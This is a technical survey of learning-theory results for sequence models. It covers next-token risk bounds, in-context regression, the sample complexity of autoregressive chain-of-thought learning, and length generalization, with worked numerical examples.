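*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) also analyzes size and memory, for the task of composing two functions on m arguments. Its lower bound is of order m log m for a single attention layer, but only of order √m when recurrent layers surround that layer. The weaker bound is consistent with an advantage for hybrids but does not prove one.

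There still seems to be no sample-complexity theorem specifically for hybrids, but the finite-precision baseline gives a crude bound. A hybrid that solves selective copying without error has zero loss, so ln(N/δ)/ε sequences are enough for the ERM over its class of N predictors. If the number of weights and the bits per weight both grow like powers of the logarithm of the task's size, so does this bound.

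## Predicting the next token: risk bounds for text models and for learning within the prompt

In most of the retrieval tasks, the input determines the output, but a text can continue in several ways. A language model therefore takes T tokens and outputs a probability for each of the K tokens in its vocabulary. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p̂(v), where v is the token that comes next and p̂(v) is the model's probability for it.

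### Excess risk as a divergence

If the next token has the true distribution p, the expected loss of a prediction p̂ is

−Σ p(v) ln p̂(v) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) + Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/p̂(v)),

where the sums run over the vocabulary. The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, which no predictor can avoid. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and p̂. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The average KL divergence over all inputs is therefore exactly the excess risk over the best of all predictors.

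For example, if two tokens are equally likely and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its expected loss is 1.20, of which 0.69 is entropy and 0.51 is excess risk. An excess risk of 0.01 raises the perplexity, which is the exponential of the risk, by about 1%.

### Why counting fails for a large vocabulary

A classical method assumes that the next token depends only on the last r tokens. It finds earlier places in the document where the same r tokens appear and counts which tokens came next. With a vocabulary of K = 50,000 tokens and a document of T = 10,000 tokens, a given token has occurred 0.2 times on average, and a given pair of tokens about 0.000004 times.

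Without further assumptions, no other method does much better. Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, determine the lowest worst-case KL risk that a predictor can reach after observing one sequence. For K ≥ 3 and T at least of order K^(r+1), it is of order

(K^(r+1)/T) · ln(T/K^(r+1)).

There are roughly K^(r+1) unknown probabilities, or 2.5 billion for r = 1, so a document would need billions of tokens. The logarithm comes from sequences with a long memory. If a sequence stays in one state for most of its length, only the rest provides information about the other states.

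Other documents help if all documents follow the same probabilities. A hundred million documents of this length contain 10^12 tokens, which is enough for r = 1 but not for r = 2, where there are about 1.25 × 10^14 unknown probabilities. If every document has its own arbitrary probabilities, the others don't help in the worst case.

### A shared function and a local one

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, study a case between these extremes. In their two-factor model, the probability that the next token is v is proportional to

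exp(⟨g(last r₁ tokens), φ₁(v)⟩ + ⟨h(last r₂ tokens), φ₂(v)⟩).

Here φ₁ maps each token to m₁ numbers between −1 and 1, and φ₂ maps it to a unit vector with m₂ entries. The functions g and h take these representations of the last few tokens as input.

All documents share g, which describes general usage. For instance, "nice" is more likely than "cat" after "the weather was" in any document. The model draws a new h for each document to represent its subject. In a story set in a bar, h makes "beer" more likely after "ordered a". The network does not receive h as input and has to infer it from the text.

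Kong and colleagues assume that g has smoothness β₁ and h has smoothness β₂ ≤ 1, so tokens with similar vectors have similar effects. They also assume that the vectors φ₂(v) cover the unit sphere almost evenly.

The transformers have L ≥ 2 blocks with softmax attention and at least r₁ + r₂ heads per layer. Their feedforward parts use ReLU and have width w and depth ℓ. They omit layer normalisation and clip the output scores to [−M, M]. The fixed positional encodings combine waves of several frequencies, so the weights need to grow only like a power of log T.

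The theorem is about the ERM on n documents, with the loss measured only at token T + 1. For large n, K and T, its expected excess risk is, up to logarithms, at most of order

M(Kd + HLd² + Lℓw² + L²ℓ + ln B)/n + w^(−4β₁/(m₁r₁)) + min over λ of [λ^(2β₂) + M²/(T·s(λ)^r₂)] + κ².

B limits the size of the weights, and s(λ) is the smallest share of the vocabulary within distance λ of any one token. κ measures how much averages over the token vectors differ from averages over the whole sphere.

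The first term is the estimation error, which has the fast rate because clipping keeps the logarithm of p/p̂ bounded. As in the norm-based bounds, the covering number of a given network doesn't depend on T. The second term is the error in approximating g. The remaining terms come from estimating h and count as approximation error because no transformer in the class can access h directly.

### Attention as a smoother over the document

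A Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts the response at a point z by averaging observed responses, with more weight on observations closer to z. With a Gaussian kernel, the weight of an observation at z_s is proportional to exp(−‖z_s − z‖²/(2λ²)), where λ is the bandwidth. If all points have the same norm, the weight is proportional to exp(⟨z_s, z⟩/λ²), so normalising the weights gives a softmax of inner products, which an attention head also computes.

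Kong and colleagues use this in a construction with two blocks:

1. The first attention layer copies the vectors of the preceding tokens to each position.
2. The first feedforward part computes g and, for every token x_t in the document, the vector φ₂(x_t)/exp(⟨g, φ₁(x_t)⟩), where g takes the tokens before x_t as input.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors, with more weight on positions where the preceding r₂ tokens resemble the last r₂ tokens of the document.
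4. The second feedforward part rescales the average to the length of h, and the output matrix computes the scores.

The division in step 2 corrects for general usage. If g makes a token three times as likely, each occurrence counts only a third as much. The expected average is then proportional to

Σ exp(⟨h, φ₂(v)⟩) φ₂(v),

which points in the direction of h, by symmetry, if the token vectors cover the sphere evenly. Its length still depends on g, through the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The construction therefore recovers only the direction of h and relies on the model's assumption that h has a fixed length.

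With m₂ = 3, r₂ = 1, β₂ = 1 and T = 10,000, the best bandwidth is about T^(−1/4) = 0.1. A circle of that radius covers 0.25% of the sphere, or about 125 of 50,000 tokens. If all tokens are equally frequent, these 125 together have occurred about 25 times in the document, compared with 0.2 times for a single token. Using nearby tokens adds a squared error of order λ² = 0.01, because h can change slightly over that distance.

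### The four terms in numbers

A corollary simplifies the bound by choosing the width w that balances the errors for g and letting the other network sizes grow only like powers of logarithms. The excess risk is then at most of order

K/n + n^(−2β₁/(2β₁+m₁r₁)) + T^(−2β₂/(2β₂+(m₂−1)r₂)) + K^(−2β₂/(m₂−1)),

again up to logarithms. The table gives the values for K = 50,000, n = 10⁸ and T = 10,000, with β₁ = β₂ = 1, m₁ = 3, r₁ = 2, m₂ = 3 and r₂ = 1.

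| Term | Value without constants and logarithms | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| K/n | 0.0005 | learning the token vectors |
| n^(−1/4) | 0.01 | learning the shared function g |
| T^(−1/2) | 0.01 | estimating h from one document |
| K^(−1) | 0.00002 | gaps between the token vectors |

The second term is the minimax rate for a fixed smooth target with m₁r₁ inputs. Halving it takes 16 times as many documents, and halving the third term takes documents four times as long. The fourth term arises because K points on the sphere are about K^(−1/(m₂−1)) apart, and the proof doesn't use a smaller bandwidth than that. If the vocabulary is small, this term stays large however long the document is, so counting works better.

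These values depend heavily on the dimensions being low. With m₁ = m₂ = 100, the last three terms are 0.83, 0.83 and 0.80. As with other smooth targets, compositional structure or low-dimensional inputs would give a faster rate for g. Kong and colleagues conjecture that low-dimensional inputs can also improve the rate for h.

The theorem also requires a token dimension d of at least 8 ln T, which is about 74 here. The input and output matrices then have over seven million weights, so the first term is about 0.07 instead of 0.0005. Each feedforward part must have at least (ln T)³ layers, or about 780. With w = 1,000, two blocks have about 1.6 billion weights, or 16 for every training document.

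The estimation error in the bound is therefore above 16. If the entries of g are at most 1 and h has length 1, giving every token the same probability has an excess risk of at most 8, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size. The table shows only how the terms scale.

### Bounded scores and one prediction per document

With the same limits on g and h, the true scores lie between −4 and 4. When K = 50,000, no token can then have a probability above about 0.056, although the next word in real text is often almost certain. Allowing a probability of 0.9 would require raising the score limit from 4 to 6.5. The required limit grows with ln K, but it is a constant in the theorem. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that real next-token distributions put almost all their weight on a few tokens, and they present the model as a starting point for theory.

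The training loss also uses only one prediction per document, although the documents contain 10^12 tokens in total. If every token counted as an independent example for learning g, the second term would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. Kong and colleagues leave open whether a faster rate involving T is possible, and consider the question less relevant because n is usually much larger than T. Some bounds for trained language models count individual tokens, but they use a different approach.

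In a much simpler model, longer sequences do reduce the number of sequences needed, even with the loss at only one position. In *Exact theory of next-token prediction*, An and Huang (2026) calculate the test error of a single attention head without softmax. The tokens are random Gaussian vectors, and a second head of the same form produces the target vector. Each sequence of length T < d provides T equations for the d unknown weights, so d/T sequences are enough if there is no noise. For d = 500 and T = 10, 50 sequences are enough.

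With noisy targets and no regularisation, the error peaks at nT = d and falls again with more data. In text, the last position supplies one observed token instead of a vector, so this result doesn't transfer directly.

Kong and colleagues analyse the ERM for simplicity, but their method also covers a network with a higher training loss, which adds an optimisation error to the bound.

### Regression inside the prompt

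Estimating h from the document is a form of in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to a new task from its input without changing its weights. Regression is a simpler case. A prompt contains T examples (x_i, y_i), followed by a query x. Each y_i is f(x_i) plus noise, and every prompt has a new function f of d variables with smoothness β. The training data are n such prompts.

The examples now come from the prompt, so the minimax rate is T^(−2β/(2β+d)). *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* proves that the ERM over transformers with only order log T parameters reaches this rate when n is at least of order T^(2β/(2β+d)) · (log T)³.

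For T = 10,000, β = 1 and d = 2, that is about 78,000 pretraining prompts, ignoring constants. According to the paper's comparison, a 2024 result by Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki requires about 9 million prompts in this case, and a 2025 result by Shen and colleagues requires about 900 million.

The network can be so small because its weights store a procedure for estimating f rather than f itself. The procedure, local polynomial regression, fits a polynomial to the examples near the query by weighted least squares. The first three blocks compute each example's position relative to the query and its weight in the fit. On the order of log T further blocks compute the powers of these positions, and each block after that performs a step of gradient descent on the squared error.

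Linear attention, which omits the softmax, is well suited to implementing gradient descent because the gradient is a sum over the examples. With high probability, gradient descent converges exponentially fast on this problem, so order log T steps are enough. The constant is still large, with 11,850 weights in each block for β = 1 and d = 2.

Local polynomials also exploit smoothness above 1, which a Nadaraya–Watson estimator cannot. Kong and colleagues therefore limit h to β₂ ≤ 1 and leave open whether a transformer could use higher-order estimates in their text model. The regression proof relies on independent examples, and whether it extends to next-token prediction is also open.

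In a simulation with 15 to 35 examples per prompt, a trained transformer had a lower error than a local cubic estimator. This is consistent with minimax optimality. The transformer was trained on about 32 million prompts from one distribution of functions and could learn what those functions typically look like, whereas the local estimator used only general smoothness.

### What more pretraining cannot remove

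For a fixed target, the excess risk can fall to zero as n grows. In both the text model and the regression task, however, each prompt has a new function. The benchmark uses that function directly, while the network must infer it from only T tokens or examples.

Suppose each prompt consists of T tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each prompt. The best possible predictor estimates this probability with a mean squared error of 1/(6(T + 2)). For T = 10 that is about 0.014, no matter how many prompts the model has trained on.

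Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the risk into two parts, the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the model's distance from the best predictor that uses only the prompt, and training can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains after reading the prompt, and it doesn't depend on the model. If the prompts come from several types of task, the uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a few are enough to identify it. The remaining uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the task itself.

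The T-dependent term of Kong and colleagues is an upper bound on an error of the second kind, but they don't prove that it is the smallest possible. All these guarantees hold on average over new prompts from the training distribution, so they don't cover types of task absent from training.

### Linear attention and recurrent models

Linear attention replaces exp(⟨q, k⟩) with a product of features of q and features of k. A model can therefore add up its summary of the prompt one token at a time, as a recurrent network does. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, prove a rate for such models when the prompt contains T unlabelled tokens from an unknown distribution. The model predicts the response to a query from that distribution. The excess risk of the ERM is at most of order

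n^(−ξ/(2ξ+γ/(γ−1))) · (log n)³,

where n is the number of contexts. The number ξ is larger if fewer token coordinates matter, and a larger γ > 1 means a stricter limit on how far the distributions may deviate from a Gaussian. For ξ = 1 and γ = 2, the rate is n^(−1/4).

The token dimension affects only the constant, but each context must contain n³ tokens, or a billion for n = 1,000. This is still far less than their theorem on distribution regression requires. For ξ = 1 and γ = 2, the running sums consist of about d·n^(1/4) numbers, regardless of prompt length.

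Two results about Mamba cover prompts of labelled examples. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers noiseless linear functions of d Gaussian inputs. One layer is trained by gradient descent on the exact expected loss, so the result doesn't show how many prompts training requires. The state becomes a weighted average of y_i x_i in which the first example has about half the weight of the last. With T examples in the prompt, half the mean squared error is then at most 3d(d + 1)/(2T), which is 0.165 for d = 10 and T = 1,000. Always predicting zero gives 5, but solving ten linear equations would give the exact answer from ten examples.

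*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) studies a nonlinear case. The output is a fixed polynomial of ⟨b, x⟩ plus noise, and the direction b changes from prompt to prompt within an unknown set of r coordinates. Some polynomials, such as z³ − 3z, are uncorrelated with z, so for these, averaging y_i x_i gives no information about b. Mamba's gate depends on y_i, which introduces higher powers such as y_i³ that do correlate with ⟨b, x_i⟩.

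A simplified Mamba layer followed by a small feedforward network then approaches the lowest possible error once T is of order r^(3k), up to logarithmic factors, where k is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. Oh and colleagues compare this with existing bounds for softmax transformers, which are also powers of r with an exponent proportional to k. The bounds are too imprecise to rank the two architectures.

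For r = 8, d = 32 and k = 1, the pretraining requirement is about 5 × 10^11 prompts with 3 × 10^29 examples each, ignoring constants and logarithms. In experiments with full-size transformer and Mamba models, prompts of 64 examples were enough for both to outperform kernel regression. When Oh and colleagues shortened the pretraining prompts to 16 examples, the transformer performed much worse but Mamba did not.

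There seems to be no theorem yet that gives a recurrent model the minimax rate for smooth functions in the prompt, but a simple construction shows how much state it would need. The model can divide the input space into about T^(d/(2β+d)) cells and keep a running count and sum of the labels in each. For T = 10,000, β = 1 and d = 2, that is 100 cells, or 200 numbers. If the functions vary enough between prompts, the state also needs at least order T^(d/(2β+d)) bits, by the counting argument for lookup tables. The state must then grow with T, but it can grow more slowly than the memory of an attention layer that keeps all T examples.

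## Generating many tokens: how sample complexity depends on the number of steps

The risk bounds for text models apply to the prediction of a single token. To generate an answer, a model appends each predicted token to its input and predicts again, so after S steps its input may be mostly its own output. In training, it usually predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, which is called teacher forcing.

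### From one wrong token to a wrong output

Suppose every prompt has exactly one correct continuation. Until its first mistake, the model receives the same input as under teacher forcing. Its output therefore contains a mistake exactly when at least one of the S teacher-forced predictions is wrong. If the prediction at each step is wrong for a fraction ε of prompts, at most a fraction Sε of outputs contain a mistake.

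How close the output error comes to Sε depends on how often mistakes at different steps fall on the same prompts. Suppose the error per step is ε = 0.001 and there are S = 1,000 steps. If the mistakes at each step fall on different prompts, every output contains a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, 63% of outputs contain one. If they fall on the same 0.1% of prompts at every step, only 0.1% of outputs contain one.

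The number of wrong tokens can grow faster, because one mistake may make every later token wrong. If it always does, the expected number of wrong tokens is up to about S²ε/2. For ε = 0.00001 and S = 1,000, that is 5 wrong tokens per output, compared with 0.01 under teacher forcing.

### Learning from answers or from whole chains

The calculation takes ε as given, but a learner can reduce ε by using more data. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) ask how much data a learner needs to get the result of S steps right. Their model applies the same function f, which maps a string to its next token, at every step. The last of the S tokens is the answer, and the tokens before it are the chain of thought. The training examples show either only the final answers or the whole chains. They assume that some f in the class generates these examples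 without error.

For a finite class, the sample complexity bound doesn't depend on S in either case. N functions produce at most N different maps from prompts to answers, so the earlier bound of ln(N/δ)/ε examples for a class with a perfect predictor still applies.

With real-valued weights, the VC dimension d of the next-token class replaces ln N, and the number of examples needed depends on whether they show the whole chain or only the final answer. For binary tokens, Joshi and colleagues prove that order dS/ε examples with only final answers are enough, up to a factor of log(1/ε), and that some classes need order dS of them. With whole chains, order d(log S)/ε examples are enough, up to the same factor.

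The proof for whole chains counts the nS prefixes in n chains. The predictions of f at these prefixes determine whether it reproduces the chains. A class of VC dimension d produces at most about (nS)^d patterns of predictions on nS inputs, and the logarithm of this bound is d ln(nS).

Training on whole chains also makes the computation easier. The learner only has to find an f that predicts every next token correctly, which is an ordinary one-step problem. With only final answers, finding f can be hard even when the one-step problem is easy.

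These bounds depend on using the same function at every step. If each step had its own function, the required data would grow in proportion to S even with whole chains.

### How final answers can hide S separate facts

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) uses a simple class to explain the factor S. For an infinite bit string a, the function f_a outputs the next bit of a if its input is a prefix of a, and 0 otherwise. The class of all such functions has VC dimension 1, because two inputs can both receive a 1 only if one is a prefix of the other, and then the longer input already contains the bit that follows the shorter one.

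Now let the prompts consist of 1 to S zeros, and let a begin with S zeros. For a prompt of j zeros, the answer after S steps is bit j + S of a. Bits S + 1 to 2S are arbitrary, so the S prompts have unrelated answers. With S = 1,000 and uniformly random prompts, 500 training answers leave about 61% of the prompts unseen. The learner can only guess on those, so its error is about 30%.

A whole chain reveals much more, because the chain from j zeros shows bits j + 1 to j + S, which include the answers to all shorter prompts. The learner can then err only on prompts longer than any in the training data. After ten chains, a new prompt is longer than all ten training prompts with probability at most 1/11.

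To get intermediate growth rates, Hanneke and colleagues allow a to have ones only at certain positions, or at shifted copies of them. The VC dimension of the S-step answers is then the largest number of allowed positions in any window of length S. For example, if the allowed positions are 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on (k² + 1 for k = 0, 1, 2, ...), a window of length 100 contains at most ten of them, and the dimension grows like √S. Up to a factor of 2, this construction gives any nondecreasing rate r with r(S₁ + S₂) ≤ r(S₁) + r(S₂), which covers essentially every standard rate between constant and linear.

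Joshi and colleagues show that sample complexity grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case when examples arrive one at a time. But it is infinite even for threshold rules on the real line.

### With whole chains, S drops out

Hanneke and colleagues use sample compression to prove that, for every class of finite VC dimension, the required number of whole chains does not depend on S. If k of the n training examples determine a predictor that is correct on all the others, its error is at most of order k ln n/n, because there are only about n^k ways to choose the k examples.

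The proof splits each chain into S next-token examples. It trains several predictors, each on order d chains, and combines their votes on each token. The number of predictors needed to get all nS tokens right is of order d*, the dual VC dimension, regardless of how large nS is. So k is of order dd*, ignoring logarithms. However, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1). For d = 20 and a million steps, the proof may therefore replace a factor of log₂ S, about 20, with a factor of about two million.

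*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removes this factor. For binary tokens, order (d + log(1/δ))/ε chains are enough to reproduce whole chains, and no method can improve on this in general. A similar dimension replaces d for larger vocabularies. The proof looks at the first token where two chains from the same prompt differ, which reduces any disagreement about chains to a disagreement about one next token. The learner is impractical because, for every new prompt, it has to build a graph of all the chains that the class could generate on that prompt and the training prompts.

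Li also shows that a simpler learner, which picks a random function among those that fit the data, can actually need the factor log S. In the example, there are 1,024 numbered items whose correct labels are all 0. The class contains the all-zero rule and every rule that gives a 1 to exactly one item. Each training sequence lists the 512 items whose number has a 1 in a particular binary place, so each new list rules out half of the remaining one-item rules. Until the learner has seen all ten lists, the rule it picks mislabels an item in any given unseen list with probability at least 1/3.

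Voting solves this problem because the wrong rules mostly pick different items. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, train about log₂(2S/δ) models on random resamples of the data and output the most frequent prediction at each step. For S = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that takes 21 models. The vote is correct at a step whenever most models are correct there, so no single model has to be correct at every step. This method achieves Li's rate for binary tokens and comes within a factor of log K of the optimum for a vocabulary of size K.

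The proven constants reverse the ranking. The error bound for the vote is at least 36,000 · (d + ln(4/δ))/n. Two lemmas in the same paper imply that any single model consistent with the chains has an error of at most

5 · (d ln(2nS + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n.

For S = 10,000 and a million chains, the factor multiplying d is about 119, roughly 300 times smaller than the factor for the vote. The bound with log S is the better guarantee at any realistic length.

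### Why log S returns for transformers

Yang and colleagues apply the framework to hard-attention transformers with prompts of length T. Teacher forcing, which here means choosing any model that fits every token of the training chains, needs on the order of LP log((T + S)P)/ε chains, up to a factor of log(1/ε). For some architectures, every learning rule needs at least on the order of LP log((T + S)P/L)/ε chains when S is large.

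Two dimensions govern these bounds:

- The trace-shattering dimension gives the upper bound. It is the largest number of prompts, each with a reference chain, for which the class can match the chains on any chosen subset of the prompts and deviate from them on all the others.
- The answer-shattering dimension gives the lower bound. It is the largest number of prompts for which the class can produce every pattern of final answers while the tokens before the answers stay the same.

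To prove the upper bound, Yang and colleagues extend their count of sign patterns to all S steps. This multiplies the number of attention comparisons by a power of the context length, but that factor appears only inside the logarithm in the bound.

The lower bound uses the same kind of lookup as the single-output bound, but here the transformer writes out the lookup table. For ten prompts, it writes all 1,024 strings of ten bits, which takes about 11,000 tokens. At the last step, it looks up the bit for its prompt in the string that its weights select. The table doesn't depend on which string that is, so each training chain reveals only the answer to its own prompt. Each added prompt doubles the number of strings, so the number of answers that can be chosen independently grows like log S.

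This is consistent with the length-free theorems, because they hold the VC dimension d fixed. A next-token model takes contexts of up to T + S tokens as input, and d can increase with that length. For hard attention, d is at most of order LP log((T + S)P), so Li's theorem also gives a bound that depends on log S.

The same theorem applies to recurrent networks. With ReLU and real-valued weights, the VC bound for a recurrent network is of order P(T + S), up to a logarithmic factor, so the sample complexity bound for learning from whole chains grows almost linearly with S. For softmax attention, the best bound on d grows like (T + S)⁴ for a fixed architecture. With 16-bit weights, d is at most 16P for all of these models, so the bound no longer depends on S.

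| Result | Next-token class | Training data | Dependence on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | any finite class | final answers or chains | none |
| Joshi and colleagues | any with VC dimension d | final answers | at most dS |
| Hanneke and colleagues | constructed examples | final answers | almost any rate from constant to linear |
| Joshi and colleagues | any with VC dimension d | whole chains | d log S |
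| Hanneke and colleagues; Li; Altabaa and colleagues | any with VC dimension d | whole chains | only through d |
| Yang and colleagues | hard-attention transformers | whole chains | LP log((T + S)P) |

Only the last row uses attention. The upper bounds for general classes cover recurrent networks and state-space models too.

### When no model in the class is correct

All these theorems assume that some model in the class generates the data exactly. For text with many possible continuations, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the true distribution p of whole outputs with the model's distribution q. They use the squared Hellinger distance

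D² = Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))²,

where the sum runs over all outputs y, averaged over prompts. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below that of the true distribution.

If the true distribution belongs to a class of N models, training with the usual logarithmic loss gives D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n for any S. Errors need not accumulate as S grows, because longer outputs also provide more tokens to learn from.

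If the class contains no correct model, the same training can choose a worse model over a better one. Suppose each prompt has one correct output of 1,000 tokens and the class contains two models. Model A is perfect on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives every correct token a probability of 1/2. Model B gives the correct first token a probability of 0.01 on every prompt and is perfect afterwards. A's expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9, and B's is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. With enough data, training chooses B, even though B's output is wrong 99% of the time and A's is wrong only 1% of the time. For outputs of 100 tokens, A's loss would be 0.69 and training would choose A.

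Rohatgi and colleagues prove that D² for the trained model can be of order S times the smallest D² in the class, even with unlimited data. They also prove that this ratio is at most of order S ln W/δ if no model underestimates the probability of a token by more than a factor W. A form of cross-validation removes the 1/δ from this bound. Without such a limit on underestimation, the ratio can be infinite.

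The loss depends on how error is measured. By KL divergence, B is the better model in the example. Altabaa and colleagues cite later work showing that the factor does not grow with S when error is measured by the KL divergence of whole outputs.

For Hellinger distance, the ρ-estimator reduces the factor to a constant. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to a whole output, using a function that stays between −1 and 1, so one long output cannot outweigh many others. In the example, the method chooses A. But it is impractical for large classes because it requires solving a min-max problem over pairs of models, with products of S probability ratios.

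Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that methods that fit one step at a time cannot avoid a factor of order S in general. I don't think this shows that the factor is unavoidable for transformers or recurrent networks, because the proof uses models with separate parameters for each step. The smallest D² in the proof's example is also only 2^(−S), so for S = 100 the trained model's error could still be of order 10^(−28) without contradicting the theorem.

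Their computational results concern models whose next-token probabilities are proportional to exp(⟨θ, φ⟩), where θ is trained and φ is a fixed list of features of the text so far. If the scores ⟨θ, φ⟩ are bounded, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of order S, up to logarithms. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor, or even certain factors that grow more slowly than any power of S. For binary tokens and any constant k, a polynomial-time algorithm can use more computation to reduce the factor to at most S/k, rounded up.

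## Testing on sequences longer than those in training

The guarantees so far assume that training and test sequences have the same length distribution. Without that assumption, even unlimited data cannot separate two predictors that differ only on longer sequences. For example, if the correct output is the sum of the tokens, f is right at every length but h only up to length T:

f(x_1, …, x_t) = x_1 + … + x_t
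h(x_1, …, x_t) = x_1 + … + x_t, plus 1 if t > T.

Both can belong to an ordinary class, since a recurrent network can count tokens in one extra state variable and compute the added term as ReLU(t − T) − ReLU(t − T − 1). *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) uses the same construction for the class of all functions that ignore token order.

Training on a distribution that includes every length doesn't guarantee accuracy on long sequences. Levin and Chandrasekaran (2026) point out in *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* that the probabilities of all lengths must add up to one, so some length is exceeded at most 1% of the time. A predictor with 1% error could be wrong on every sequence longer than that. The long test sequences also have to resemble the short ones in some way. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Sparsity for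 Length Generalization in Transformers* that otherwise the test distribution could consist of a single long sequence on which the learned predictor fails.

### Restricted models and sparse targets

One solution is to exclude predictors like h from the class. Ahuja and Mansouri consider models that apply a trained function to each token, add the results and pass the sum through one invertible layer. Suppose the learned and true models agree on sequences of length T. Then, up to a linear map, changing one token changes both sums equally, so the learned and true token functions differ by at most a constant. Because the sums match at length T, T times that constant is zero. The constant is therefore zero, and the models agree at every length.

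Similar results hold for attention without softmax and for restricted state-space and recurrent models. All of these results assume unlimited training data and a model class that contains a perfect predictor, so they don't show how many training sequences are needed.

Golowich and colleagues also restrict the target. Its output depends on k tokens, where k doesn't grow with sequence length, and the remaining tokens are independent noise. Their model is an idealised attention head that scores groups of k tokens by content and relative position, using only groups that fit in a fixed-size window. If the best predictor in the class has error at most δ at every length, the learned predictor has error at most η_T η_M T M² δ, where T is the training length, M is the test length, and η_T and η_M measure how unevenly the relevant positions are distributed at those lengths.

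In the paper's natural example, η_T = T, so for T = 50 and M = 500 the factor multiplying δ is about 3 × 10^11. The theorem is therefore useful mainly when the class contains a perfect predictor. The window is also a strong restriction, but position coupling, which gives related tokens the same position number, can remove it. In string reversal, for example, each output token gets the position number of the input token it copies.

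Golowich and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of a few marked bits in sequences of 20 to 50 tokens. When the training sequences had at most eight marked bits, the models generalised almost perfectly to 500 tokens.

### Short strings that stand in for long ones

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives bounds on how long training sequences must be for transformers with one or two layers to generalise to longer sequences. The analysis uses limit transformers, an idealisation with unlimited context. In these models, position codes repeat with period Δ, and any other positional effect depends only on the distance to one of the last τ tokens.

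The proofs replace a long string with a short one on which the target and the learned transformer each give nearly the same output as before. This is possible because an attention head computes an average. If 30% of the tokens it attends to are a's, a thousand tokens can give nearly the same result as a million. So if the learned transformer agrees with the target on short strings, it must nearly agree on long ones. The argument doesn't apply to the predictor h, because h depends on the absolute length.

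For one layer at p bits of precision, agreement to within ε up to length T implies agreement to within order ε at every length if T is at least of order

max(2^(p/γ), M²Δ^7 K^6 τ²/ε²).

M measures the size of the weights, K is the vocabulary size and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. The first term comes from rounding. The model multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the length, so at length 2^(p/γ) every attention weight below the maximum rounds to zero and softmax becomes hard attention. With p = 16, this happens at 65,536 tokens for γ = 1 and at 4.3 billion for γ = 0.5. The second term is about 73,000 when K = 3, ε = 0.1 and all other quantities equal 1. When K = 50,000, the factor K^6 alone is about 10^28.

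This version requires a small error on every short string. Izzo and colleagues also prove a version for average error, where each sequence has its own randomly drawn token distribution and its tokens are drawn independently from that distribution. If all token distributions are equally likely, T must grow like ε^(−4), the error on long sequences is of order √ε instead of ε, and the bound contains a factor of 16^K.

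The two-layer analysis assumes exact arithmetic and ordinary softmax, because the second layer's inputs are continuous mixtures of tokens. The required length is then the product of a power of 1/ε and a complexity measure that grows exponentially with the first layer's weights.

Izzo and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to compute a function of token proportions or the average of every p-th token, and two-layer transformers to predict what follows earlier occurrences of the last k tokens. On every task, the test loss levelled off as test sequences grew. The plateau was lower after training on longer sequences and higher for harder versions of each task. Attention was nearly uniform over the relevant positions and close to zero elsewhere, as the one-layer proof assumes. These results support the direction of each dependence but don't test the large exponents.

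Levin and Chandrasekaran generalise the idea by comparing inputs through random samples of their tokens. Their guarantees cover functions that vary continuously with the distribution of these samples, including some transformers that ignore token order. Duplicating every token doesn't change this distribution, so the guarantees cover an average over the tokens but not a sum, which would double.

### When no formula for the training length exists

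A third approach is to choose the simplest predictor that fits the data, which favours f because h needs a longer description. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies this approach. The learner succeeds once the training data include all strings up to the length complexity, the shortest length at which any two different predictors of the allowed size can be told apart.

For transformers, the usual measure of simplicity is the size of a program in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count earlier positions with some property and compare the counts. For example, the programs "more a's than b's" and "9 times the number of a's is at least 10 times the number of b's" agree on every non-empty string of fewer than 21 letters, but differ on strings with 11 a's and 10 b's. For one-layer programs, the length complexity grows only polynomially with the constants in the program.

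For transformers with two layers, no computable formula bounds the training length needed to generalize to longer sequences. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves this using programs that accept a string only if its letter counts solve a given polynomial equation. Training data can distinguish such a program from one that rejects everything only if the data include a solution. With a computable bound on the length, an algorithm could decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers by checking every string up to the bound. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

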